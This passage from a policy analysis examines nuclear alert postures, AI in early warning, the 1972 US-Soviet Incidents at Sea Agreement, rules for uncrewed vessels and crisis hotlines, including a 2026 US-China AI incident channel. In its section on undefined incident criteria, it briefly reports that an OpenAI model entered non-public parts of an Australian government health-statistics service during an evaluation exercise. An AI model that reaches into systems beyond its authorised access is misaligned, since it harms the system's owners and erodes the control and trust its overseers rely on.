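The main argument against de-alerting is that it would be least stable in a crisis, when leaders most need time. Suppose two countries store their warheads apart from their missiles and each needs 24 hours to put them back. If one starts six hours before the other, its missiles will be usable for six hours while its rival's are not. It could attack during those hours, and a rival that foresaw this would want to start first. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy rejected lower alert rates for land-based missiles on the grounds that they would give an adversary a reason to attack before the missiles were back on alert. A bipartisan commission under William Perry and James Schlesinger, both former defence secretaries, had reached a similar conclusion in 2009, although it also urged longer decision times for the American and Russian presidents.

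Chambers and colleagues add two objections. A race to restore readiness would bring nuclear weapons into a crisis earlier than otherwise. Crews who no longer trained for daily alert would also lose skill, and they would have to handle warheads again in the middle of a crisis.

The usual reply is that submarines remove the need to hurry. A country that finishes first gains little by attacking silos if it cannot also find the submarines that would retaliate. Chambers and colleagues oppose de-alerting, but they provide much of the evidence for this reply. They found no credible threat to American missile submarines on patrol, and thought Russia almost certainly could not destroy a large part of the American arsenal unless it became much better at tracking them. A Russian commander who won the race by six hours would therefore still face devastating retaliation. The 2015 Carnegie paper also argued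 that both countries had forces that could survive a first strike.

The reply works better for the United States than for Russia. Russia depends more on land-based missiles, and in 2019 it kept most of its mobile launchers in garrison and most of its submarines in port. Chambers and colleagues took this as a sign that Moscow did not fear a surprise attack, but this practice also meant that fewer Russian weapons would survive one. They reported that Russia had shown little interest in joint limits on readiness. Russia's position resembles Germany's before 1914, because a rule giving everyone more time would most disadvantage the state that relied on speed. Podvig nevertheless thought that the American posture might be the bigger problem, because the United States had built its system to launch before impact.

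Submarines are also of little use if nobody can send them an order. A president might feel pressed to launch early because an attack on Washington could kill the people entitled to give orders, or cut their communications. Chambers and colleagues therefore rank resilient communications near the top of their recommendations. The Soviet Union dealt with the same fear in the 1980s by building a partly automatic system called Perimeter. If contact with the leadership failed and nuclear explosions had occurred, a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to the remaining missiles. The National Security Archive reports that Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that the system relied so heavily on automation and on so few people. Yet a leader who trusts such a system has less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning.

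The fear of losing a re-alerting race is a weak reason for a country to keep silo missiles ready to launch within minutes if it has submarines at sea and communications that would survive an attack. It is a stronger reason for a country without them.

### American, Russian and Chinese postures in 2026

New START, the last treaty that capped the American and Russian long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026. It limited warheads and launchers but not how quickly either side could fire, so its end did not by itself change anyone's alert posture. The United States, Russia and China do not publish full counts of the weapons they keep ready to launch, but Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, gives totals for launchers. The United States and Russia have fewer than 800 each, and China has an estimated 550, including silos that do not yet hold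 missiles.

The United States retains the option to launch nuclear weapons before an incoming attack lands. In 2019, only its silo missiles and patrolling submarines could carry out a nuclear strike on very short notice. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, was still urging nuclear-armed states to abandon prompt retaliation in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026). Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile attack among the conditions that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. That wording allows a launch before impact, even if Podvig is right that Russian commanders would normally wait for explosions.

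China has changed the most. It long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which imposed a physical delay without any treaty. In recent years it has built hundreds of silos, as well as early-warning satellites and radars. The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese forces describe a move towards "early warning counterstrike", the Chinese form of launch on warning. A missile in a silo can be fired faster than one whose warhead is in storage and is easier for an enemy to find, so the new silos give Beijing both the means and a reason to decide faster.

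The end of New START could indirectly increase the pressure on Washington and Moscow to launch quickly. Chambers and colleagues note that the United States had cut its silo missiles to one warhead each, which made each silo a less attractive target. Both countries may now load more warheads on each missile. A missile with three warheads is a more tempting target and a greater loss if destroyed, so a president would have a stronger motive to launch it before an attack arrived.

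### Whether AI in early warning would give leaders more time

On this timeline, faster analysis of warning data would gain leaders little time. Radar can confirm an attack only once a missile rises above the horizon, so AI cannot bring forward the confirmation at about minute 15. It can only shorten the analysis and briefing in the eight minutes that follow. If it saved four of those minutes, a president would have seven minutes to decide instead of three.

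A government confident enough in its software could gain much more time, about ten minutes, by acting on the satellite report alone and skipping the radar check. This would be dangerous because checks against independent sensors showed that the 1979 and 1980 alarms were false, and in 1983 the satellites were wrong. AI can therefore safely lengthen the time for a decision only if governments keep requiring confirmation from a second sensor.

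AI might add more decision time before an attack begins. Chambers and colleagues recommend watching more closely for signs of preparation, such as unusual movements of nuclear forces, which could give a government hours to consult. John Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, accepts that AI could detect and track such movements more consistently. A mistake at this stage would also do less harm, since it would prompt planning rather than a launch.

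The same ability could undermine the argument from submarines. Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI that could reliably find mobile launchers and submerged submarines would make a country less sure that it could retaliate after an attack. The country would have more reason to strike first in a crisis. He concludes that the risks of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits of better warning.

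The June 1980 alarm suggests how new errors might arise. Officers gave weight to a crude count of missiles although direct sensor data contradicted it. Podvig asks what they would have done with a detailed assessment from an advanced AI system. A call to NORAD might not have helped, because the people there might not have known how the software reached its conclusion. Such a system would also have no record of a real nuclear missile attack to learn from, so its developers would have to rely heavily on simulations. In 1979, a simulation was realistic enough to be mistaken for an attack, and fighters took off in response.

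Military organisations sometimes accept more false alarms in exchange for speed. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, found that American doctrine for regional missile warning does this to give forces time to react. This is sensible when a warning sends soldiers into shelters but would be reckless if it could lead to a nuclear launch, so software that serves both purposes would need a different warning threshold for each.

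Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any state intending to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but that its use in the surrounding intelligence and conventional systems was all but certain. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI had become integral to the command's mission, where it helps interpret large streams of data. Pledges to keep a human in charge of the launch order do not cover the use of AI in analysis before that order. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will choose from an algorithm's menu of responses without considering anything else.

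A more reliable warning system would not necessarily make leaders more patient. Forden argued that the best way to help Russia would be to increase its confidence in its own sensors, since a leader who can see that no missiles are coming has no reason to fire. Podvig, however, thought that repairing the Russian system would probably increase the risk of an accidental launch. Good sensors prevent some false alarms, but when an alarm does come, a leader who trusts the system may be less likely to wait than one who distrusts it.

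## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In Moscow on 25 May 1972, John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, commander of the Soviet Navy, signed an agreement on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. It restricted behaviour that could leave a captain only seconds to judge whether an attack was real. It did not limit the number of ships or their weapons, or tell captains how long to wait before firing.

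### Collisions and close passes

During the 1960s the Soviet Navy grew from a coastal force into an ocean-going one, and the Soviet and US fleets began to harass each other. Chai (2003), in *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait*, lists the usual methods. Ships forced others to swerve, and aircraft flew low over ships. Crews aimed guns, torpedo tubes and missile launchers in mock attacks, or shone searchlights into the other ship's bridge.

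In May 1967, American and Soviet warships collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The damage was limited to dents and broken guardrails. In *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, Griffiths (2010) thinks the collisions were probably accidents, since many Soviet captains had little experience of manoeuvring at close quarters. The political reaction worried him more. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, said that future orders to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. Gorshkov answered that it was not hard to imagine what would happen if warships started shooting when they collided.

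A year later a Soviet bomber making repeated low passes over the aircraft carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's whole crew. The United States had already proposed talks that March. Moscow accepted in November 1970, and the two sides reached an agreement after only two rounds of negotiation.

### The rules

The agreement's basic rule is that ships must stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision. They must not disrupt the other side's formations or get in the way of a carrier that is launching aircraft. They may still follow and watch each other, but from a safe distance. The agreement bans simulated attacks on ships and aircraft, as well as aerobatics over ships. When ships manoeuvre within sight of each other, they must use internationally recognised signals. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

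Under one rule, each side should normally give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, such as a live-fire exercise, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. This works like a limited form of minimum decision time for planned events, and anyone can check it because the notices go out to all mariners and pilots.

Soviet negotiators wanted the agreement to set exact minimum distances, but the Americans refused, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute by Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College. The Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could discuss the issue again later. In 2016 a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet still complained that the agreement did not say how close was too close. Moss suggests that exact distances might now make sense, because radar and GPS make them easy to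 measure and because American captains must defend their ships once they see hostile intent.

A minimum decision time would raise the same problem. "Adequate time for review" would be easier to agree on than "ten minutes", but much harder to enforce. A fixed number would make a breach easier to prove, but captains would also know exactly how quickly they could act without breaking the rule.

### What the annual review did

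Each navy passes its complaints to the other through naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations from both navies are supposed to meet once a year to discuss them. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 nearly interrupted these meetings. In April 1980 the USS Harlan County was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and the US Navy complained of eight incidents in just over two weeks. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the US Navy's chief, considered postponing that year's meeting, which was due in Moscow in May.

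Winkler (2022) reports in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that a Pentagon lawyer argued against postponing the review, because it was the place to seek redress and a postponement might let Moscow claim that the agreement needed renegotiating. The Americans went but turned down the more lavish entertainment. Their hosts kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

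John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the United States also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers observing American exercises.

The agreement could also resolve problems between annual meetings. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the U.S. Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out". The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) quotes his recollection that the Soviets stopped.

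### How much credit the agreement deserves

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) gives the best-known figures, a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years, which come from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired admiral. But a book by Winkler, described in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, lists just over 300 reportable incidents from 1972 to 2016, including those with China, or about seven a year. At 40 a year, the US and Soviet navies would have passed 300 by 1980. The two counts must define an incident differently, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

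The fall in incidents is itself much less doubtful. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them.

Other things changed around the same time. The United States left the Vietnam War, which had brought the two fleets close together, and Soviet captains gained experience. Relations also improved for a few years, but they had worsened again well before Lehman spoke in 1985, so better relations cannot be the whole explanation. The best evidence that the agreement worked comes from cases in which one navy complained and the other changed its behavior. Most accounts of these cases come from American naval officers and officials, who had some reason to speak well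 of their own agreement.

The agreement never stopped a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage, and two Soviet warships deliberately bumped them. Griffiths notes that both governments had ordered these actions at the highest level. The agreement still helped afterwards. Four months later, admirals from both navies discussed the incident frankly at the annual review, and in 1989 the two governments settled the legal question behind the incident.

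The agreement outlived the Soviet Union. The reviews lapsed for several years at a time, but delegations met in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Russian aircraft have nevertheless made dangerous passes since Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In November 2017, one fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane.

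### Why both navies kept to it

A captain can see and photograph another ship cutting across his bow, so neither side needed inspectors or access to the other's secrets to know whether the agreement's rules were working. Checking how long a rival's officer waited before approving a strike would require such inspectors or access.

Both navies were also at risk. A collision could sink either ship, and the men who died in 1968 were on the side doing the harassing. Chai puts this shared interest first among the reasons the agreement succeeded. He also credits its success to naval officers having written it and to the reviews attracting little publicity. An admiral could admit in a closed meeting that one of his pilots had flown too low, which would have been hard for a foreign minister to say publicly.

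Obeying the rules reduced each navy's fighting power very little. Both navies could still follow each other, gather intelligence and sink each other's ships if war came. The negotiators left out rules that might have weakened them more. An encyclopedia entry, *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, notes that the United States insisted on excluding encounters between submarines. A submarine that signalled its position would lose most of its value, because it needs to stay hidden.

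In 1972, neither the American nor the Soviet navy relied on buzzing the other's ships for a military advantage. A force whose plans for winning depend on speed, as the German army's did before 1914, would find it harder to accept a minimum decision time for AI-assisted strikes.

### Why the US–China arrangements worked less well

In 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea, but they did not agree on rules of conduct. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days after their emergency landing. The two sides did not hold a special meeting under the 1998 agreement until September.

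In March 2009, five Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship. Two of them, both cargo ships, tried to snag the Impeccable's towed sonar cable and then stopped in front of the ship. Griffiths contrasts this with the 1988 Black Sea incident, when captains on both sides could talk to each other as it happened and their admirals could review it later.

A 2014 memorandum between the United States and China added rules of behaviour at sea, and a 2015 supplement covered encounters between aircraft. Both documents draw on the non-binding Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which more than 20 navies adopted in 2014. Yet American and Chinese warships have come within 40 metres of each other, and their aircraft within 6 metres, according to *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023).

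The 2014 rules are much like those of 1972, so their wording is probably not the main problem. A bigger difference is that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted their navies free to sail anywhere on the high seas, while China objects to American surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and regards it as a threat. A rule that makes surveillance safer therefore mostly helps the United States.

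In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024) goes further and argues that China deliberately makes these encounters seem risky to discourage American operations. He adds that Beijing treats military contacts as a reward for good behaviour and withholds them when relations are bad, which is when they would be most useful. Shugart is a retired American submarine officer inferring Chinese motives, but China's record of refusing contacts fits his account. If he is right, danger at sea is partly useful to Beijing, whereas by 1972 it was doing the American and Soviet navies more harm than good.

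China also does much of its harassing with ships that naval agreements do not cover. Pedrozo found that two civilian agencies were responsible for most of the interference with American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009. Anthony and colleagues note that talks on naval risk have left out coastguards and maritime militias, some of which are heavily armed. An agreement on AI-assisted strikes could have the same gap if it bound only the regular armed forces.

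Pedrozo, who advised the American side in the 1998 negotiations, opposed signing an agreement with China modelled on the 1972 one, partly because it would treat the Chinese navy as an equal. That objection is weaker now than when he wrote, when the United States had 11 aircraft carriers and China had none in service, but his point about the law of the sea still holds.

### The drone over the Black Sea

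On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American drone in international airspace over the Black Sea and destroyed it. Before the collision, Russian aircraft dumped fuel and flew in front of the drone. Shugart writes that this conduct would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

Older maritime law has a similar gap. Under the treaty text printed in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette, a warship must be "manned by a crew". Shugart finds that the 2014 US–China memorandum also appears to leave out uncrewed warships. Under it, captains should not shine lasers at people, but it includes nothing about blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link. A US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1990), comes closer to covering drones, since they are equipment and the agreement applies to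 interference with command networks that could harm people or damage equipment.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) that rules closing the gap probably would not have prevented the drone collision, because nothing stops a state that wants to break them. A rule would still have given American officers a specific violation to raise at a review.

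Removing the crew also changes the incentives. No American lives were at risk, so a Russian pilot could expect a milder response than if he had killed someone. Shugart sees a possible benefit here, because states can damage each other's machines during a crisis without having deaths to avenge. But removing crews also reduces the shared danger that gave both sides a reason to follow the 1972 rules.

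### Rules for autonomous vessels and aircraft

Two years before the collision, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). The agreement would set rules for how autonomous vessels and aircraft behave when they meet another country's forces, especially in peacetime or a crisis. Their main argument is that outsiders can see what a drone does but not its code. An agreement on behaviour would therefore avoid the hardest part of verifying an agreement on software.

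Horowitz and Scharre also look to maritime prize law, which for centuries governed how warships and privateers could treat the ships they met. Captains then were out of contact with their governments for long periods, as an autonomous vessel may be if its communications fail. But Horowitz and Scharre note that the comparison is limited, because a captain can interpret an order such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war", while software follows its programming even when it no longer suits the situation.

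One proposal is a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous systems fire only after being fired on. If every country adopted it, encounters between these systems would start a fight only if one malfunctioned. Waiting would be very risky for a crewed warship, because in naval missile combat the side that first attacks effectively tends to win. If an uncrewed vessel waits too long, it is lost but no one dies. Uncrewed vessels are therefore one of the few cases where states might accept a wait even in self-defence.

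States may abandon a rule if following it puts too much at risk. Prize law required submarines to surface before attacking merchant ships, which exposed them to gunfire, and the rule collapsed in the First World War. A minimum decision time might also collapse for autonomous vessels carrying expensive missiles, since their owners would have more to lose by waiting.

In 2024, CNAS sorted possible rules by whether a rival could check compliance. A rival could check a vessel's position, speed, lights, markings and radio broadcasts, and some of its weapons. It could not readily tell whether software or a distant operator was steering, or what the vessel would do under attack. CNAS recommends that the United States and its allies first declare that they will apply the existing codes to their own uncrewed systems, then negotiate with China. Under its proposals, either side could suspend most of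 the rules at any time, which makes them easier to abandon as well as to sign.

### A sample clause

A clause that added a wait to these rules could read:

> An uncrewed vessel that detects a ship of the other party approaching within two nautical miles shall warn that ship by radio, light and sound. For two minutes after the warning begins, the uncrewed vessel shall not fire, aim weapons radar, jam or ram. The wait ends early only if the other party fires on the uncrewed vessel.

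The clause lists actions because nobody outside the vessel can see when its software classifies a ship as hostile. It covers every uncrewed vessel, including those steered remotely, because a rival could not tell which ones a person is steering.

| Part of the clause | What the approaching ship could observe |
|---|---|
| Warning at two nautical miles | The signals, and the distance on its own radar |
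| No aimed radar, jamming or ramming | Most breaches, as they happen |
| No firing for two minutes | Any early shot, timed from the warning |
| Exception for a vessel under fire | Its own firing, though the two sides may dispute who shot first |
| What the vessel would do after two minutes | Nothing, unless the encounter lasts that long |

The numbers suit ships because a ship at 30 knots covers only one nautical mile in two minutes, so it would still be about a mile from a stationary vessel when the wait ended. A jet at 500 knots would cover nearly 17 miles in that time and be far past the vessel. If the clause applied to aircraft, it would in effect ban firing at an aircraft making a single close pass unless the aircraft fired first.

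The warning should not depend only on the digital system ships use to broadcast their identity and position, because its signals are easy to fake. In June 2021, false signals showed a British and a Dutch warship heading for the Russian-held naval base at Sevastopol while both were in another port. Anthony and colleagues report that Russia was apparently responsible. Lights and sound are harder to fake from a distance, and radar can confirm that a real ship is there.

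A navy could test part of the clause in peacetime by sending a ship to within two miles and recording whether the warning came. It would also learn how the vessel reacts, and in a real attack it could use the two minutes to get into position or to board. The owner could shorten the wait by changing the software, and the other side might not find out until a vessel fired early.

Even then, the captain under fire would not know whether the vessel had malfunctioned or been ordered to shoot. Under the 1972 agreement, he could report the incident and leave it for the attachés and the next review to address. But other armed vessels nearby would be running the same software, so the two governments would need an answer within minutes.

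## Crisis hotlines and the 2026 US–China AI incident channel

A hotline is a communication link that two governments keep ready for emergencies. Under a minimum decision time, a government that had to wait before using force could use the hotline to ask its rival what was going on. Without one, it could only recheck its own information. For example, if an uncrewed vessel fired by mistake, only its owner would know that nobody had ordered the shot, so the other government would have to ask.

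### Cuba and the 1963 link

On 26 October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy suggesting a way out of the crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The letter reached the US embassy in Moscow at 9:43 a.m. Washington time. The embassy had to translate it, encrypt it and transmit it in sections, and the last section arrived at the State Department at about 9 p.m. Before Kennedy replied, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with tougher terms.

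The Soviet embassy in Washington also relied on slow communications. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the ambassador, recalled that his staff handed their coded cables to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, he had the message read on the radio to save time.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it was working by the end of August. It connected teletype machines, which print typed messages, because a leader can study a written text but may mishear an interpreter on the telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated the message and could check the original wording. The Pentagon sent messages at roughly 60 words a minute, so 300 words took about five minutes. Machines encrypted each message with a tape of random characters that both ends held and used only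 once. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier.

Operators took turns testing the link every hour. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, among other things, and the Soviets sent passages from Chekhov.

Moscow first used the link in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war began between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Robert McNamara, the US Defense Secretary, later recalled that the line ended at the Pentagon and that staff had to extend it to the White House that morning. If he remembered correctly, nearly four years of hourly tests had confirmed that the machines worked but had not established whether a message could reach the president quickly.

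The two governments exchanged about 20 messages during the six days of the war. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying, so that nobody would think they were joining the war. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, replied about an hour later that he had passed the message to Egypt.

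Two days later, Kosygin sent his most threatening message, warning that the Soviet Union might act on its own, including by military means, if Israel did not stop fighting. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, was in the White House and checked that the Russian text really contained the word "military". Johnson replied about 50 minutes after Kosygin sent the message. Meanwhile, he ordered American warships closer to Syria. The fighting stopped later that day, mainly because Israel had taken the territory it wanted, so the hotline probably did more to prevent a misunderstanding on 8 June than to end the war.

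In October 1973, during the next Arab–Israeli war, Leonid Brezhnev used the link to complain to President Nixon that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. But he sent the most dangerous message of the war, another threat to act alone, through Dobrynin, who read it over the telephone to Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State. American officials had a fast way to answer, but they chose to put their forces on higher alert worldwide that night before sending a written reply the next morning.

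The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on which events required a message until September 1971. Each then had to notify the other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They also had to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1987 they agreed to add centres, staffed day and night, for routine notifications.

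### Calls that China did not take

The United States and China have had a link between their leaders since 1998 and a defence telephone line since 2008. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States said it had used the wrong coordinates. President Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not speak to him for a week. After the collision off Hainan in April 2001, the US ambassador could not get Chinese officials to return his calls for roughly 12 hours.

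In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The following February an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

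Chinese officers have taken some important calls. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that he had called his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. He assured Li that the United States was not going to attack.

Caution may explain some of the silences. Chinese officers generally need political approval before discussing a crisis with foreigners, and their leaders may want to know what happened before giving it. The 2023 refusal was a political choice, which fits Shugart's view that Beijing treats military contact as a reward for good behaviour. A longer minimum decision time would allow for a slow answer, but it would not help if Beijing refused to answer.

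### The channel agreed in Washington

US officials proposed the AI incident channel when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the meeting to 20 September and reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the countries' first AI dialogue within their trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

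Two days earlier, CNN had revealed the near-interception of the Chinese cargo ship. A commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), presents that incident as the reason for the channel, but its evidence is the order of the dates, and it acknowledges that neither government has linked the two. Officials had probably been preparing the proposal for more than two days.

President Trump and Xi Jinping approved the idea of an AI incident channel at their Washington summit, which ended on 25 September 2026. Both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, in almost identical texts that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China expected it "in November 2026".

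The other difference is that the American text covers "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese one covers AI. Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. But few people would call a drone's autopilot a super intelligence, so a government that did not want to report an autopilot accident could claim that the channel did not apply.

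Lonergan classifies the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, meaning a notification, contact or rule of conduct meant to reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their arsenals. It is voluntary, and neither side can verify or enforce it. The White House does not want it to expand much. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

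The same summit produced a second promise that may matter more for military decisions. China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the AI talks, but his department does not command ships or aircraft. An officer deciding whether to fire on a Chinese drone would need to reach the people who control it.

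### What happened in November

The channel was still a plan when Bessent described it at a gala in New York on 10 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). He wanted either government to be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. He also expected the November talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary mentioned neither topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and by 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the talks.

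Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left disputes over AI chips unresolved. Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This principle does not settle who would answer a hotline call. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri discussed what the dialogue should take up next in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). A caption in that article still listed the exchange as due that month, but none of these accounts establishes whether officials held it.

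### What the two governments have not defined

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what kind of notice each side would give. The original American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security. According to Huxiu, the two sides mainly disagree about who would decide whether an incident is that serious, and China wants equal treatment and does not want Washington to set the threshold alone.

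In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An incident in June 2026 suggests how this might happen. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese military network, Beijing would have good reason to suspect a cyberattack, and an early message from Washington might be the only sign that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

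The ship incident would fit the channel less well. As American forces prepared to board, they thought their intelligence was good and did not know they had an AI incident to report. A trigger such as "an AI system has malfunctioned" would therefore have applied only after an analyst found the error, when the danger had passed. To be useful earlier, the channel would have to carry questions about planned operations as well as reports of failures.

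Staffing and response times are also undefined. EconoTimes notes that public statements do not identify who would run the channel or what should follow an alert. In its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, an account tied to Chinese state television, wanted the November talks to settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens when a side fails to report. A Chinese source close to the negotiations told the account that the September talks had been too short for such details.

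A reporting deadline would limit how long a government could take to report an incident, whereas a minimum decision time would set how long it must wait before attacking. The reporting deadline would have to be shorter than the minimum decision time, because a 24-hour deadline would not help a rival that had to wait only ten minutes.

### How long a call takes

Suppose American software again recommends stopping a Chinese cargo ship, and the minimum decision time starts with the recommendation. The table gives illustrative estimates of how long officials would need to ask Beijing about the ship. In the prepared case, both sides staff the line day and night and have practised using it. In the unprepared case, they have to find the right people and get permission to talk.

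| Step | Prepared (minutes) | Unprepared (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone detects a reason for doubt | 1 | 30 |
| Staff check their own sources | 5 | 60 |
| The right official in Beijing answers | 2 | 30 |
| Beijing translates the question | 2 | 20 |
| Beijing finds out and replies, and Washington translates the reply | 10 | 180 |
| **Total** | **20** | **320** |

The historical cases fall between these totals. In June 1980 NORAD took about 15 minutes to judge the missile data false, and in June 1967 Johnson took about 50 minutes to answer Kosygin, for a total of about 65 minutes. Software can now translate a message in seconds, but someone would still want to check a word like "military", as Thompson did.

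A five-second minimum would be over before anyone had detected a problem, let alone called Beijing.

Even in the prepared case, a ten-minute minimum would end just as Beijing received the translated question, so the force could strike before anyone there had looked for an answer. Ten minutes might be just enough for a warning that needs no reply, such as a message that a drone has malfunctioned. Messages translated in advance, with blanks for the time and place, would save a minute or two. A question and an answer would take about 20 minutes at best, so any minimum shorter than that would depend on other safeguards.

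A six-hour wait would cover even the unprepared case, with 40 minutes left for someone to read the reply and change the order. It would not have covered the 12 hours of silence in 2001. It would be unacceptable for defence against a missile but would do little harm in the case of a cargo ship. At 15 knots, the ship would travel 90 nautical miles in that time, and a navy could follow it.

A hotline is harder to use during a nuclear warning. A 20-minute exchange would fit within a 30-minute missile flight, but not within the roughly eight minutes between radar confirmation and the president's last chance to launch before impact. Officials would have to call as soon as satellites reported a launch, without waiting for radar to confirm it.

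Even a prompt answer might not help much. Beijing might not know what was on a privately owned ship, might warn the captain, or might lie, and Washington would have trouble telling which. In the real incident, a senior American analyst reread the report and found that it did not hold up. Rechecking the report would probably have been more useful than asking Beijing about the cargo. A call would have been more useful for arranging an inspection in port, or for explaining that a boarding party was not the start of a larger attack.

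### When nobody answers

An unanswered hotline call can make a crisis worse. American officials may take China's silence as a sign that it is hiding something or preparing to attack, whereas they would read nothing into its silence if there were no hotline.

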